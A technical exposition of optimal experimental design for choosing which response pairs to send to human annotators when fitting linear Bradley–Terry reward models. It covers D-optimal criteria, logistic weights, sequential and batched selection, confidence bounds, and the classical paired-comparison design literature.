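# Optimal experimental design for choosing preference queries in linear reward learning

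## The problem of choosing which response pairs to label

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with which measurements to take when each one costs money. Reward learning for language models has a version of this problem because collecting human preferences takes paid human time. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic method into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

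A single preference label gives only one bit of information about one response pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes. The label records only that the annotator preferred the second answer.

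A model can produce another dozen responses in seconds, but labels can be very expensive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may need an expert. So a developer can easily have far more pairs than anyone will ever label. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, which is to sample several responses to each prompt at different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), pick two at random, and send those to annotators. It puts typical datasets at 1,000 to 100,000 prompts, with a similar number of labels and one to a few dozen responses per prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 12 responses each, the pool holds 660,000 pairs, and a labelling budget of n = 10,000 covers 1.5% of them.

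Choosing pairs at random wastes labels on comparisons that reveal little. Scheid and colleagues sketch a case with three responses in which the two best lie close together in feature space, so comparing them yields almost no information, while comparing either with the distant third is informative. The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* claim that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation cost, but give no source for the figure.

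The set-up varies a little between papers. Zhao and Jun fix one pair per prompt, so the choice is among prompts. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) has L questions with K answers each and a budget on the number of questions. In that paper, annotators can rank a list or grade single answers. The mathematics below covers pairs.

### The linear Bradley–Terry model

Let φ(x, y) be a vector of d numbers that describes response y to prompt x. In practice it usually comes from a language model with its output layer removed. The model assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ*·φ(x, y), with an unknown weight vector θ*. For a response pair, write z for the feature difference, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The first response then wins with probability

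p = σ(z·θ*), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The reward gap is z·θ*. When the gap is 0, the labeler is equally likely to choose either response. The labeler chooses the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' features. Any feature that always takes the same value for both responses, such as one that depends on the prompt alone, therefore cancels out of z, and no number of labels can determine its weight. Liu and colleagues recommend either adding a normalising constraint or interpreting the fitted model only through the comparisons it implies.

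Given n labelled pairs, with yᵢ = 1 if the first response of pair i won and 0 otherwise, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ that maximises

Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(zᵢ·θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ·θ)) ].

As Liu and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs.

### What one label contributes

Take a single term of that sum. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), its gradient in θ simplifies to (y − σ(z·θ)) z: the surprise in the label, times the feature difference. Differentiating again gives the second derivative,

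−σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ.

The Fisher information is the expected value of the negative second derivative. Since the second derivative does not depend on the label y, the Fisher information is σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ, which equals p(1 − p) z zᵀ at θ*.

Independent labels add their information. A design λ gives pair z the share λ_z of the budget, so n labels carry n·M(λ, θ), with

M(λ, θ) = Σ λ_z σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ.

Dropping the weights σ′ leaves the covariance matrix

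V(λ) = Σ λ_z z zᵀ.

We can compute V from the features before collecting any labels, but M depends on θ, which we need the labels to estimate.

The factor σ′ measures how unpredictable the label is. It peaks at 0.25 for an exact tie and drops to 0.09 when one response wins 90% of the time, and to about 0.01 at 99%. For the same z, one label on a tie gives about as much information as 25 labels on a 99-to-1 pair. The other factor, z zᵀ, matters just as much. Two near-identical responses also make a near-tie, but comparing them gives almost no information because z is close to zero. A near-tie is informative when the two responses are quite different but about equally good overall.

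For large n, the error θ̂ − θ* is approximately Gaussian with covariance M(λ, θ*)⁻¹/n. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) states this standard result for comparisons of K responses at once. The estimated reward gap of any pair z, labelled or not, then has variance of about zᵀM⁻¹z/n. For finite samples, *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) proves an upper bound on the mean squared error matrix of a regularised estimate, again in terms of the Fisher information.

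### The fixed-design error bound

The standard finite-sample guarantee is a lemma of Zhu and colleagues. Fix the n pairs in advance, and let V be their covariance matrix. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ (V + κI) (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + κB² ).

The symbols are as follows.

- d is the number of features, n the number of labels, and δ the failure probability that the user of the bound will tolerate.
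- B is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and L an upper limit on the length of any φ(x, y). The estimate θ̂ also obeys the limit B.
- κ > 0 is a small constant that keeps V + κI invertible (I is the identity matrix). If V is already invertible, κ can be zero.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB)) is the smallest value that σ′ can take under those limits.
- C is a universal constant that the lemma leaves unspecified.

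(The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents of γ, while its proof derives 2LB. The proof is right: a difference of two vectors of length L can have length 2L.)

Since σ′ is at least γ, the average negative log-likelihood has curvature at least γV in every direction. Its gradient at θ* is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so a concentration inequality limits the gradient to order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) in the norm defined by (V + κI)⁻¹. Because the gradient at θ* is small and the curvature around it is bounded below, the minimum must be near θ*. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives the bound.

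Unless C is well below one, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything at an ordinary budget. With LB = 1, γ is about 0.105. For n = 10,000 and d = 768, which is the width of GPT-2 small and the smallest feature dimension in Liu and colleagues' table, the right-hand side is about 2.6·C, while true reward gaps under these limits never exceed 2. At LB = 3 the bound is about 40 times looser. It is more useful for showing how the error depends on the design than for its numerical values.

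Zhao and Jun use a tighter confidence interval from earlier work by Jun and colleagues. For one fixed pair z, it limits the error in the reward gap to 2.4·√(zᵀM⁻¹z/n) times a factor that grows only as the square root of a logarithm. This bound no longer includes 1/γ or √d, but it requires zᵀM⁻¹z/n to be below roughly 1/(115d) for every labelled pair. Those values, weighted by σ′, always sum to d over the n labels, so the condition needs at least about 460d² labels, which is 46,000 for d = 10 and around 270 million for d = 768.

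### Why a small eigenvalue leaves a direction unknown

If we ignore κ, the left-hand side of Zhu and colleagues' bound is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the labelled pairs. The right-hand side does not depend on which pairs were labelled. A developer who used the whole labelling budget on one pair would therefore get the same guarantee as anyone else, but would learn only that pair's reward gap.

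The choice of pairs determines the shape of the region that the bound describes. If r is the right-hand side of the bound, the set of all θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ r² is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate θ̂, called the confidence ellipsoid. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of V, and the half-axis for an eigenvalue μ has length r/√μ. A small μ means that the labelled pairs differed little in that direction, so θ can vary widely along it without contradicting the data. If μ = 0, θ can move any distance along it.

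Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses, whose features are (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,1,0). The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so the true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and the fourth response is best. Suppose n − 1 labels compare the first response with the second, a feature difference of (0,1,0), and one label compares the second with the third, a feature difference of (1,0,0). Then V is diagonal with entries 1/n, (n − 1)/n and 0.

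Along the first coordinate the half-axis is r√n. Since r shrinks like 1/√n, the half-axis never shrinks as labels are added. The estimate of the first weight depends on a single label, which is wrong 27% of the time. When it is wrong, the fitted model tends to favour one of the two worst responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss in true reward is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. In their simulations with 10 to 500 labels, the error in the V-norm fell steadily while the choice of response got no better.

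Their remedy is pessimism, meaning a policy that marks down responses the data cover badly. Design changes the data instead. Split 500 labels evenly between the same two pairs, and the half-axis along the first coordinate drops from about 22r to 1.4r, while the one along the second grows from r to 1.4r. The price for learning the first weight is a 40% wider interval on the second, which seems an excellent trade. (The zero eigenvalue along the third coordinate does no harm here, because no two of these responses differ in it.)

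Real feature spaces make the problem worse because they can have thousands of dimensions. Each label adds at most one direction to V, so n labels cover at most n directions. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 1,000 labels and 4,096 features, at least 3,096 directions have eigenvalue zero under any design. This matters if the responses people care about differ in those directions.

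Design criteria differ in how they measure the size of the ellipsoid. For example, D-optimal designs minimize its volume, and G-optimal designs minimize the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z over the pool.

### Choosing before, between or after labels

The developer may choose all n pairs before any label arrives. Scheid and colleagues argue for this offline regime because annotation projects rarely let the developer see one pair's label before choosing the next pair. It also makes the labels independent given the pairs, as the fixed-design bound requires. But θ is unknown when the pairs are chosen, so an offline design has to use V, or M at a guessed value of θ.

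A compromise is to choose pairs in batches. The developer picks a few hundred pairs, sends them out for labelling in parallel, refits θ̂, and uses M(λ, θ̂) to pick the next batch. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses batches to compare whole trajectories of an agent, on the grounds that querying a human in every round is impractical, and selects the queries within each batch by D-optimal design.

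In the sequential regime, the learner picks one pair, sees its label, and picks again. Zhao and Jun analyse this regime, which they note is a special case of batching. Adaptivity weakens the statistical guarantee because later pairs depend on earlier labels, which breaks the independence that the fixed-design bound relies on. Zhu and colleagues remark that the comparable bounds for dueling bandits, the problem of learning online from comparisons, have extra logarithmic factors.

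Waiting for labels before choosing the next pair can help only when the selection rule uses θ̂. Zhu and colleagues suggest a pure-exploration rule that doesn't use it. Their rule always labels the pair with the largest zᵀ(V + κI)⁻¹z, which is the pair that past data cover worst. Because V contains only features, the entire sequence of pairs can be computed before the first label is collected.

### The two assumptions

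All of this assumes that the features are known. If φ changes during training, every z changes too, and a design computed from the old features may cover the new ones badly. φ normally does change, because developers usually train the whole network and not just a final layer of weights. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to non-linear rewards, but with an added error term that is proportional to the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as n grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

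The other assumption is that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which all annotators share one θ*, the win probability depends only on the reward gap, and labels are independent. Independence matters more here than for random sampling because a design will often assign many labels to the same pair. Ten different annotators give ten draws, whereas one annotator asked ten times may repeat the first answer. If annotators hold different values of θ, the average win rate is in general no longer a logistic function of z, so the weights σ′ in M are wrong. V does not use those weights, which is some reason to prefer it, although it is cruder, when the labels may not follow the model.

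## D-optimal designs and their dependence on the unknown reward

A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. The ellipsoid has half-axes r/√μ₁, …, r/√μ_d, so its volume is proportional to rᵈ/√(μ₁⋯μ_d), where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that defines it. Their product is the determinant of that matrix. For a given r, a D-optimal design therefore maximises det V, or det M if the information matrix M defines the ellipsoid.

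The two pairs in Zhu and colleagues' example have feature differences (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). If the first pair gets a share q of the labels, the determinant over the two coordinates that vary is q(1 − q), which is largest at an even split. Raising q from one label in 500 to one in two increases the determinant from 0.002 to 0.25 and shrinks the area of the ellipse by a factor of 11.

Taking the d-th root makes determinants easier to interpret in many dimensions. Since n labels carry information n·M and det(nM) = nᵈ det M, the d-th root is proportional to the number of labels. A design whose d-th root is half that of another therefore needs twice as many labels to reach the same volume. The ratio of the two designs' d-th roots is called the D-efficiency.

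Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose this criterion because a badly estimated direction of θ* can put responses in the wrong order, and maximising the determinant spreads information over all directions. This is only partly right, because although the determinant is zero if any direction gets no information, eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 give the same determinant as 1 and 1. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give more practical reasons: the D-criterion needs no matrix inverse, unlike A-optimality (which minimises the trace of M⁻¹), and the developer doesn't have to specify which rewards are to be predicted, as G-optimality requires. The D-criterion's ranking of designs also does not depend on the units of the features, because any invertible linear change of features multiplies every design's determinant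 by the same factor.

### Designs with and without the label weights

Maximising det V(λ) requires only the features. Shen and colleagues point out that V would be the exact information matrix, up to a constant, if annotators returned numerical reward gaps with Gaussian noise instead of binary choices. Maximising det M(λ, θ) accounts for the binary labels but requires a guess at θ. The result is a locally optimal design, which is the best design if the guess is right but may be poor otherwise.

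The unweighted design, which maximises det V, is also locally optimal, for the guess θ = 0. Under that guess, either item in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, so every weight is 0.25 and M = V/4.

The weights lie between γ and 0.25. Replacing each weight by these extremes shows that the unweighted design has a D-efficiency of at least 4γ. With LB = 1 this bound is 42%, so ignoring the weights requires at most 2.4 times as many labels as the optimal design. With LB = 3 the bound drops to 1%.

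### The most informative difference in one dimension

Suppose there is a single feature, the true parameter is θ = 1, and the developer can choose any feature difference z = s. One label then carries information s²σ′(s). The logarithm of this is 2 log s + log σ(s) + log(1 − σ(s)), and its derivative is

2/s + 1 − 2σ(s) = 2/s − tanh(s/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives s·tanh(s/2) = 2, whose solution is s ≈ 2.40. The better response wins about 92% of the time at that difference.

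| Feature difference s | Win probability | Weight σ′(s) | Information s²σ′(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 |

When two responses are nearly tied, at s = 0.1, the label is almost completely unpredictable, yet it carries less than 1% of the information of a label at s = 2.4. As s grows, the label becomes more predictable, but s² initially grows faster than the unpredictability falls, so the information increases at first. Even at s = 6, where the better response loses about once in 400 comparisons, a label carries about 36 times as much information as it does at s = 0.1.

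For a general θ the best difference is 2.40/|θ|, so a locally optimal design can be inefficient when the guess for θ is wrong. A developer who guesses θ = 1 picks z = 2.4. If θ is actually 3, the reward gap at that difference is 7.2, almost every label is predictable in advance, and the design needs 11 times as many labels as the optimal one. If θ is actually 1/3, it needs about 3 times as many. Guessing too small a θ therefore wastes more labels than guessing too large a one. Maximising det V is the extreme case of guessing too small, because in one dimension it always picks the largest difference in the pool.

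With more features, an exact tie between two very different responses is informative about most directions. But if a design consists only of exact ties, the determinant of M(λ, θ*) is zero, because M(λ, θ*)θ* = Σ λ_z σ′(z·θ*) z (z·θ*) = 0. Every label would be a coin flip whether the true parameter were θ*, 2θ* or −θ*, so no number of labels would be enough to distinguish a good response from a bad one.

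### Remedies for an unknown θ

The simplest remedy is to work in batches. A pilot batch, chosen without θ, gives a first estimate θ̂, which is then used to compute M. Shen and colleagues do this over several rounds. In a "past-aware" variant, they add the information from earlier rounds before taking the determinant, so that each new batch adds information where earlier labels provided little.

When a pilot has fewer labels than features, the z vectors of its pairs are typically linearly independent, and some θ then predicts every label correctly. Scaling up this θ always increases the likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood estimate diverges, all predicted win probabilities go to 0 or 1, and the plug-in weights go to zero. A penalty or a length limit on θ prevents this, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the length of θ̂ and therefore the weights used in the design.

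One way a prior over θ can help is by adding its information to M. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each component of θ, the developer maximises det(nM + I/τ²), which is positive even before there is a label for every direction. *Action*, a chapter of Stanford's course material on learning from human preferences, derives the same matrix for τ = 1 as the curvature of the log-posterior at its peak. The added term stabilises the determinant, but the weights inside M still come from a single estimate of θ.

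The other is to average log det M(λ, θ) over the prior, so that the design accounts for a range of values of θ. In the one-dimensional case, if θ is equally likely to be 1/3, 1 or 3, the average is largest at z ≈ 1.6, where the efficiencies are 15%, 81% and 42% respectively. The design for θ = 1 alone has efficiencies of 31%, 100% and 9%. Averaging therefore lowers the efficiency at θ = 1 and raises the lowest efficiency only modestly, from 9% to 15%.

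The last remedy is to re-estimate θ after every label or batch and pick the next pair using the new estimate. Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019), in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*, study this approach for a class of models that includes logistic regression. They prove that the estimate θ̂ converges to the true θ, and that the design approaches local D-optimality at the true θ, if the possible designs and parameters form closed and bounded sets and some continuity conditions hold.

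Choosing points in batches can break this guarantee. The algorithm in *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) adds p points at a time, where p is the number of model parameters, and selects them as the best design with exactly p distinct points. If the best design overall needs more than p distinct points, the algorithm generally does not converge to it, even when θ̂ converges to the true value.

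### The greedy determinant rule

Sequential methods need a quick way to score candidates. Let M now stand for the total information collected so far, and let w = σ′(z·θ̂) be the weight of a candidate pair. Then

det(M + w z zᵀ) = det(M) · (1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z).

This holds because, with u = M^(−1/2) z, the left-hand side equals det(M) · det(I + w u uᵀ). The matrix I + w u uᵀ scales vectors along u by a factor of 1 + w‖u‖² and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so its determinant is 1 + w‖u‖². Substituting ‖u‖² = zᵀM⁻¹z gives the result.

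The pair with the largest w·zᵀM⁻¹z therefore increases the determinant most. Here w is the variance of the label, and zᵀM⁻¹z is the variance of the pair's estimated reward gap. If w is the same for every pair, choosing this pair is the pure-exploration rule of Zhu and colleagues.

For example, suppose θ̂ = (1, 0) and past labels supplied information of 20 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second.

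| Feature difference z | Predicted win probability | Weight w | zᵀM⁻¹z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.0055 | 0.001 |
| (2.4, 0) | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.29 | 0.022 |
| (3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.045 | 2.45 | 0.111 |
| (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.500 |

The rule picks (0, 2), a predicted tie between two very different responses, which increases the determinant by 50%. The difference that was ideal in one dimension scores poorly because past labels already cover that coordinate well. Without the weight, (3, 2) would rank first, even though an annotator would almost certainly confirm the prediction.

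To choose a batch, the developer can add w z zᵀ to M after each pick and rescore the pool without waiting for the label. Taking the K highest-scoring pairs at once is faster, but near-duplicates of the best pair also score highly and can fill the batch.

### Sequential selection with the logistic weights

Liu and colleagues use the greedy rule to choose pairs and annotators together. Each annotator has a reliability β, which may vary by topic, and prefers the first response with probability σ(β z·θ*). The information in a label is then β²σ′(β z·θ*) z zᵀ. After each label, the algorithm refits θ̂, recomputes all the weights, and selects the highest-scoring combination of pair and annotator. A small multiple of the identity keeps the information matrix invertible in the early rounds and then drops out.

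The most reliable annotator is provably not always the most informative one. In one dimension, for a pair with reward gap g and an annotator with reliability β, the information factor β²σ′(βg) peaks at β = 2.40/g. A more reliable annotator is less informative because their answers are too predictable.

Liu and colleagues argue that two earlier methods, those of Scheid and colleagues and of *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, may produce suboptimal designs under the Bradley–Terry model because they maximise det V, which omits σ′. For their own method, they prove that √n(θ̂ − θ*) converges to a Gaussian with covariance M(λ*, θ*)⁻¹, where λ* is the D-optimal design for the true θ*. Not knowing θ* in advance therefore makes the estimate no less precise in the limit. The theorem holds the pool fixed while n grows without bound, so annotators must label the same pairs repeatedly.

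Their simulation supports the objection. It has five features, a pool of 10,000 pairs and 1,000 labels. To isolate the effect of pair selection, one variant chooses pairs by the weighted rule and annotators at random. The generalised variance (the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix), in units of 10⁻¹¹, was 41 for this variant when it selected one pair at a time, 463 for the unweighted design and 190,035 for random selection.

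The fifth roots of these ratios give the smaller differences in the number of labels needed. Random selection would need about 5.4 times as many labels as the weighted rule. It would need 3.3 times as many as the unweighted design, which in turn would need 1.6 times as many as the weighted rule. With batches of 50 or 100, this last factor rises to about 2.5. Part of the weighted rule's advantage over the unweighted design may come from β, because only the weighted rule used each annotator's true reliability.

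The paper also reports the average distance between θ̂ and θ*: 1.48 for weighted pair selection, 1.84 for the unweighted design and 3.30 for random selection. Since θ* has length 1.12, these figures, taken at face value, mean that an estimate of zero would have been closer to θ* than the estimates from all three methods were on average.

The tests on language-model data go against the objection. The tests used 3,072 features from Gemma-7b-it, a Google language model, and 5,000 labels from PRISM. Liu and colleagues scored the reward models on nine subsets of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners. With batches of 100, weighted pair selection alone did worse than random selection on all nine subsets and worse than the unweighted design on seven. With batches of 50, it beat random selection on four. The reward models also chose among two to four responses. With batches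 of 100, human ratings of the chosen responses averaged 68.4 for weighted pair selection, 68.7 for the unweighted design and 69.3 for random selection.

The full method, which also chooses annotators, did much better, beating random selection on all nine subsets with batches of 50 and on eight with batches of 100. In these experiments, choosing good pairs helped only when combined with choosing good annotators.

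The paper does not explain why pair selection alone did so badly. One likely reason is that 5,000 labels for 3,072 features are far too few for the limit theorem to apply, so the weights came from a poor θ̂. Batching may also have contributed, since the algorithm fills each batch with the K highest-scoring pairs. Whatever the cause, the optimality proof gives little assurance at budgets of this size, and the cruder det V was the safer choice here.

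### Randomised exploration with unweighted designs

An agent that learns a task by trial and error has no ready-made pool of queries, so it must produce the behaviour that annotators compare. Finding the pair of policies whose comparison would be most informative is computationally intractable in general. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses randomness to avoid this problem.

1. Fit θ̂ to the labels so far and train a comparison policy for that reward.
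2. Draw a random θ̃ from a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance proportional to V⁻¹. Train a policy for θ̃, run both policies and record the two trajectories as a pair, without a label. Repeat with new draws until the recorded pairs would raise det V by a set factor.
3. From the recorded pairs, pick greedily by det V, with repeats allowed. Stop as soon as the determinant reaches the level that labelling every recorded pair once would have given.
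4. Send the chosen pairs to annotators in parallel and return to step 1.

The random draw in step 2 is a form of Thompson sampling, which means sampling a plausible world and then acting optimally in it. The draws vary most along directions where V has small eigenvalues, so the policies tend to differ along directions that past labels have covered least.

The paper deliberately uses V instead of M. Adding a pair changes V by a single term z zᵀ, so a short formula can update its inverse. M can't be updated this way because every refit of θ̂ changes the weights of all earlier labels. Using V adds a factor of √(1/γ) to the confidence radius. Weighted confidence sets avoid this factor, but it reappears in the final bounds on the agent's performance, so according to the paper they offer little benefit.

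The main theorem bounds regret, the total reward the agent gives up compared with the best policy. Over T rounds, regret is at most on the order of √(d³T/γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. The design step leaves this bound unchanged up to a constant factor, so the theorem shows only that skipping labels does little harm. The bound is very loose for long tasks because feature differences add up over a trajectory. With LB = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, reward gaps can reach 20, which makes √(1/γ) about 22,000.

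The experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with preferences computed from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, the version with D-optimal selection performed best and used the fewest labels. Even the version that labelled every pair needed only 150 labels, against 4.9 million reward readings for standard reinforcement learning. But the other versions labelled every pair they recorded, and none labelled an equally small random sample, so the experiment does not show whether D-optimal selection helped or the task simply needed few labels.

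### Confidence bounds for adaptively chosen pairs

Letting early labels influence which pairs come next can bias simple estimates. Suppose two responses are tied, and the developer asks for a second label only if the first response loses the first comparison. Half the time, the first response wins and its observed win rate is 100%. A quarter of the time it loses and then wins, for a rate of 50%, and a quarter of the time it loses twice, for a rate of 0%. The expected win rate is 62.5%, although the true probability is 50%.

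In this example, the number of labels reveals the first result, since a single label means the first response won. *Optimal Relevant Subset Designs in Nonlinear Models* (2021) makes the same point more generally, that an adaptive design may itself carry information about the parameters. An analysis that treats the chosen pairs as fixed ignores this information, so the fixed-design bound no longer applies.

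A weaker property than independence survives. When the developer picks a pair, its label is still in the future, so the error y − σ(z·θ*) has mean zero given everything that happened before. Sums of such errors are martingales, and they obey concentration inequalities much like those for independent terms. Liu and colleagues use one to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ M̂ (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ √( (C₁/n) · [ d log(e + C₂n/d) + log(2/δ) ] ),

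where M̂ is the average information per label at θ̂, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the limits on features, parameters and annotator reliability. The fixed-design bound has d in place of d log(e + C₂n/d). If C₂ = 1, the logarithm widens the interval by a factor of about 1.7 for n = 10,000 and d = 768, and by 2.6 for d = 10.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound in terms of V that includes a similar logarithm so that it holds at all times simultaneously. A developer can therefore check the interval after every batch and stop when it is narrow enough, which a bound for one fixed n does not permit.

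## What statistics and psychometrics established about paired-comparison designs

The linear Bradley–Terry model is much older than reward modelling. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to estimate the strength of chess players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reintroduced it in 1952, using data from taste tests of pork.

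Chess players and pork samples were modeled without features, so each item had its own reward. This approach requires many comparisons when experimenters build items from attributes, because ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 possible items and more than 500,000 pairs. But if the reward is a sum of one effect per attribute, there are only ten numbers to estimate, and a few well-chosen pairs can be enough. Quenouille and John worked on such factorial designs for paired comparisons in 1971, and El-Helbawy and Bradley derived some optimal ones in 1978. In the early 2000s, Graßhoff, Großmann, Holling and Schwabe extended the theory to attributes with any number of levels. The coded attributes are a feature vector φ, so this is the linear reward model, except that the experimenter can set the features freely.

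### Designs when all items are assumed equally good

Most of this work assumes that θ = 0, so every item is equally good and every label is a coin flip. This is unrealistic, but it makes the problem linear, because M reduces to V/4, as in the previous section, and no longer depends on unknown parameters. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (Nyarko and Schwabe, 2018) can therefore derive designs for choice experiments from a linear regression model.

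For items without attributes, the D-optimal design then compares every pair equally often. For items with attributes, the optimal design depends on which effects the experimenter wants to estimate. For example, four binary attributes, coded +1 and −1, give 16 items and 120 pairs. If the labels are spread evenly over all pairs that differ in a given number of attributes, Nyarko and Schwabe's formulas for V give the following information per label.

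| Attributes that differ | Pairs | Information on each attribute's own effect | Information on each two-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 32 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

An experimenter who cares only about the attributes' own effects should use the eight pairs of exact opposites. Uniform sampling over all 120 pairs yields information of 2.13 per effect, so it needs 1.9 times as many labels for the same precision. But the pairs of opposites carry no information about two-way interactions, because the product of two attributes stays the same when both change sign.

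To estimate all ten effects at once, the D-optimal design puts 60% of the labels on pairs that differ in two attributes and 40% on pairs that differ in three. The information on each effect is then 2.4, and uniform sampling needs only 12.5% more labels to match this. The large saving came from assuming no interactions.

The best number of attributes to vary within a pair depends on how many levels each attribute has. Nyarko (2019) reports in *Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* that, with six attributes, the best pairs for estimating two-way interactions differ in three attributes if each has two levels, but in five if each has 20. Nyarko also considers showing only some of the attributes, for respondents who cannot take in many at once. The best pairs for estimating main effects then differ in every attribute shown.

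### Designs as weighted graphs

Once the items are not equally good, the label weights matter and the optimal design changes with θ. A graph makes the change easier to follow. Go back to m items that each have their own reward, draw a node for each item, and join two nodes if the design compares them. The edge between items u and v gets the weight

c_uv = λ_uv σ′(g_uv),

where λ_uv is the pair's share of the labels and g_uv its reward gap. The information matrix M is then the graph's Laplacian: each off-diagonal entry is −c_uv, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights at that node. Adding a constant to every reward changes no win probability, so M always has one zero eigenvalue. Fixing one item's reward at zero removes it, along with one row and column.

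Röttger and colleagues use Kirchhoff's matrix tree theorem, a classical result about Laplacians. By this theorem, the determinant of the reduced matrix is a sum over spanning trees, which are sets of m − 1 edges that connect all the items. Each tree contributes the product of its edge weights. If a design leaves the items in two unconnected groups, there is no spanning tree and the determinant is zero.

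The other fact treats the graph as an electrical network in which each edge is a resistor with conductance c_uv. The effective resistance R_uv between two items is then n times the large-sample variance of their estimated reward gap. Edges in series add their resistances, just as the errors of two independent estimates add up. Röttger and colleagues show that a design is D-optimal exactly when

σ′(g_uv) · R_uv ≤ m − 1

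for every pair, with equality for the pairs it uses. (This is the equivalence theorem of the next section, applied to items.) The left-hand side is the score that the greedy determinant rule gives a pair.

### Three items

Let three items have equal successive gaps a, so that the best beats the worst by 2a. Suppose the design spends half its labels on best against middle and half on middle against worst. Each edge has conductance σ′(a)/2 and resistance 2/σ′(a), and the two in series give a resistance of 4/σ′(a) between best and worst. The two pairs in use meet the condition with equality. The unused pair meets it if 4σ′(2a)/σ′(a) ≤ 2, which means

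2σ′(2a) ≤ σ′(a).

Since σ′(x) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh x), this condition becomes cosh²a − cosh a − 1 ≥ 0. It holds when cosh a is at least the golden ratio, about 1.618, which means a is at least about 1.06. At that threshold, each item beats the next about 74% of the time. For a at or above it, the D-optimal design never compares the best item with the worst.

At a = 2, for example, each edge has a resistance of 19.0. The resistance between best and worst is 38.1, and multiplying it by σ′(4) = 0.018 gives 0.67, well under the limit of 2. The estimated gap between best and worst is the least certain of the three, but comparing them directly would add little information because the best item wins 98% of the time. At a = 0.5, the same calculation gives 3.3, so the direct comparison is worth including.

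Below the threshold, maximising the determinant gives the best-against-worst pair a share of (2σ′(2a) − σ′(a))/(4σ′(2a) − σ′(a)).

| Gap a | Win probability between neighbours | Optimal share for best against worst | D-efficiency of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 29% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 6% | 96% |
| 1.06 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0% | 70% |

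The design for widely spaced items requires knowing their order. At a = 2, an experimenter who mistakes the worst item for the middle one compares the worst item with each of the other two, and the D-efficiency falls to 41%. Dividing the comparisons equally among the three pairs would have kept it at 77%.

In *Optimal Design for the Bradley–Terry Paired Comparison Model*, Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) begin by working out the case of three items. Because the structure of the optimal design depends so much on the parameters, they propose maximin efficient designs, which maximize the lowest efficiency over all parameter values. For items without attributes, comparing all pairs equally often is such a design. Averaging any design over all relabellings of the items gives each pair an equal share of the comparisons, and this averaging can't reduce the lowest efficiency because log det is concave.

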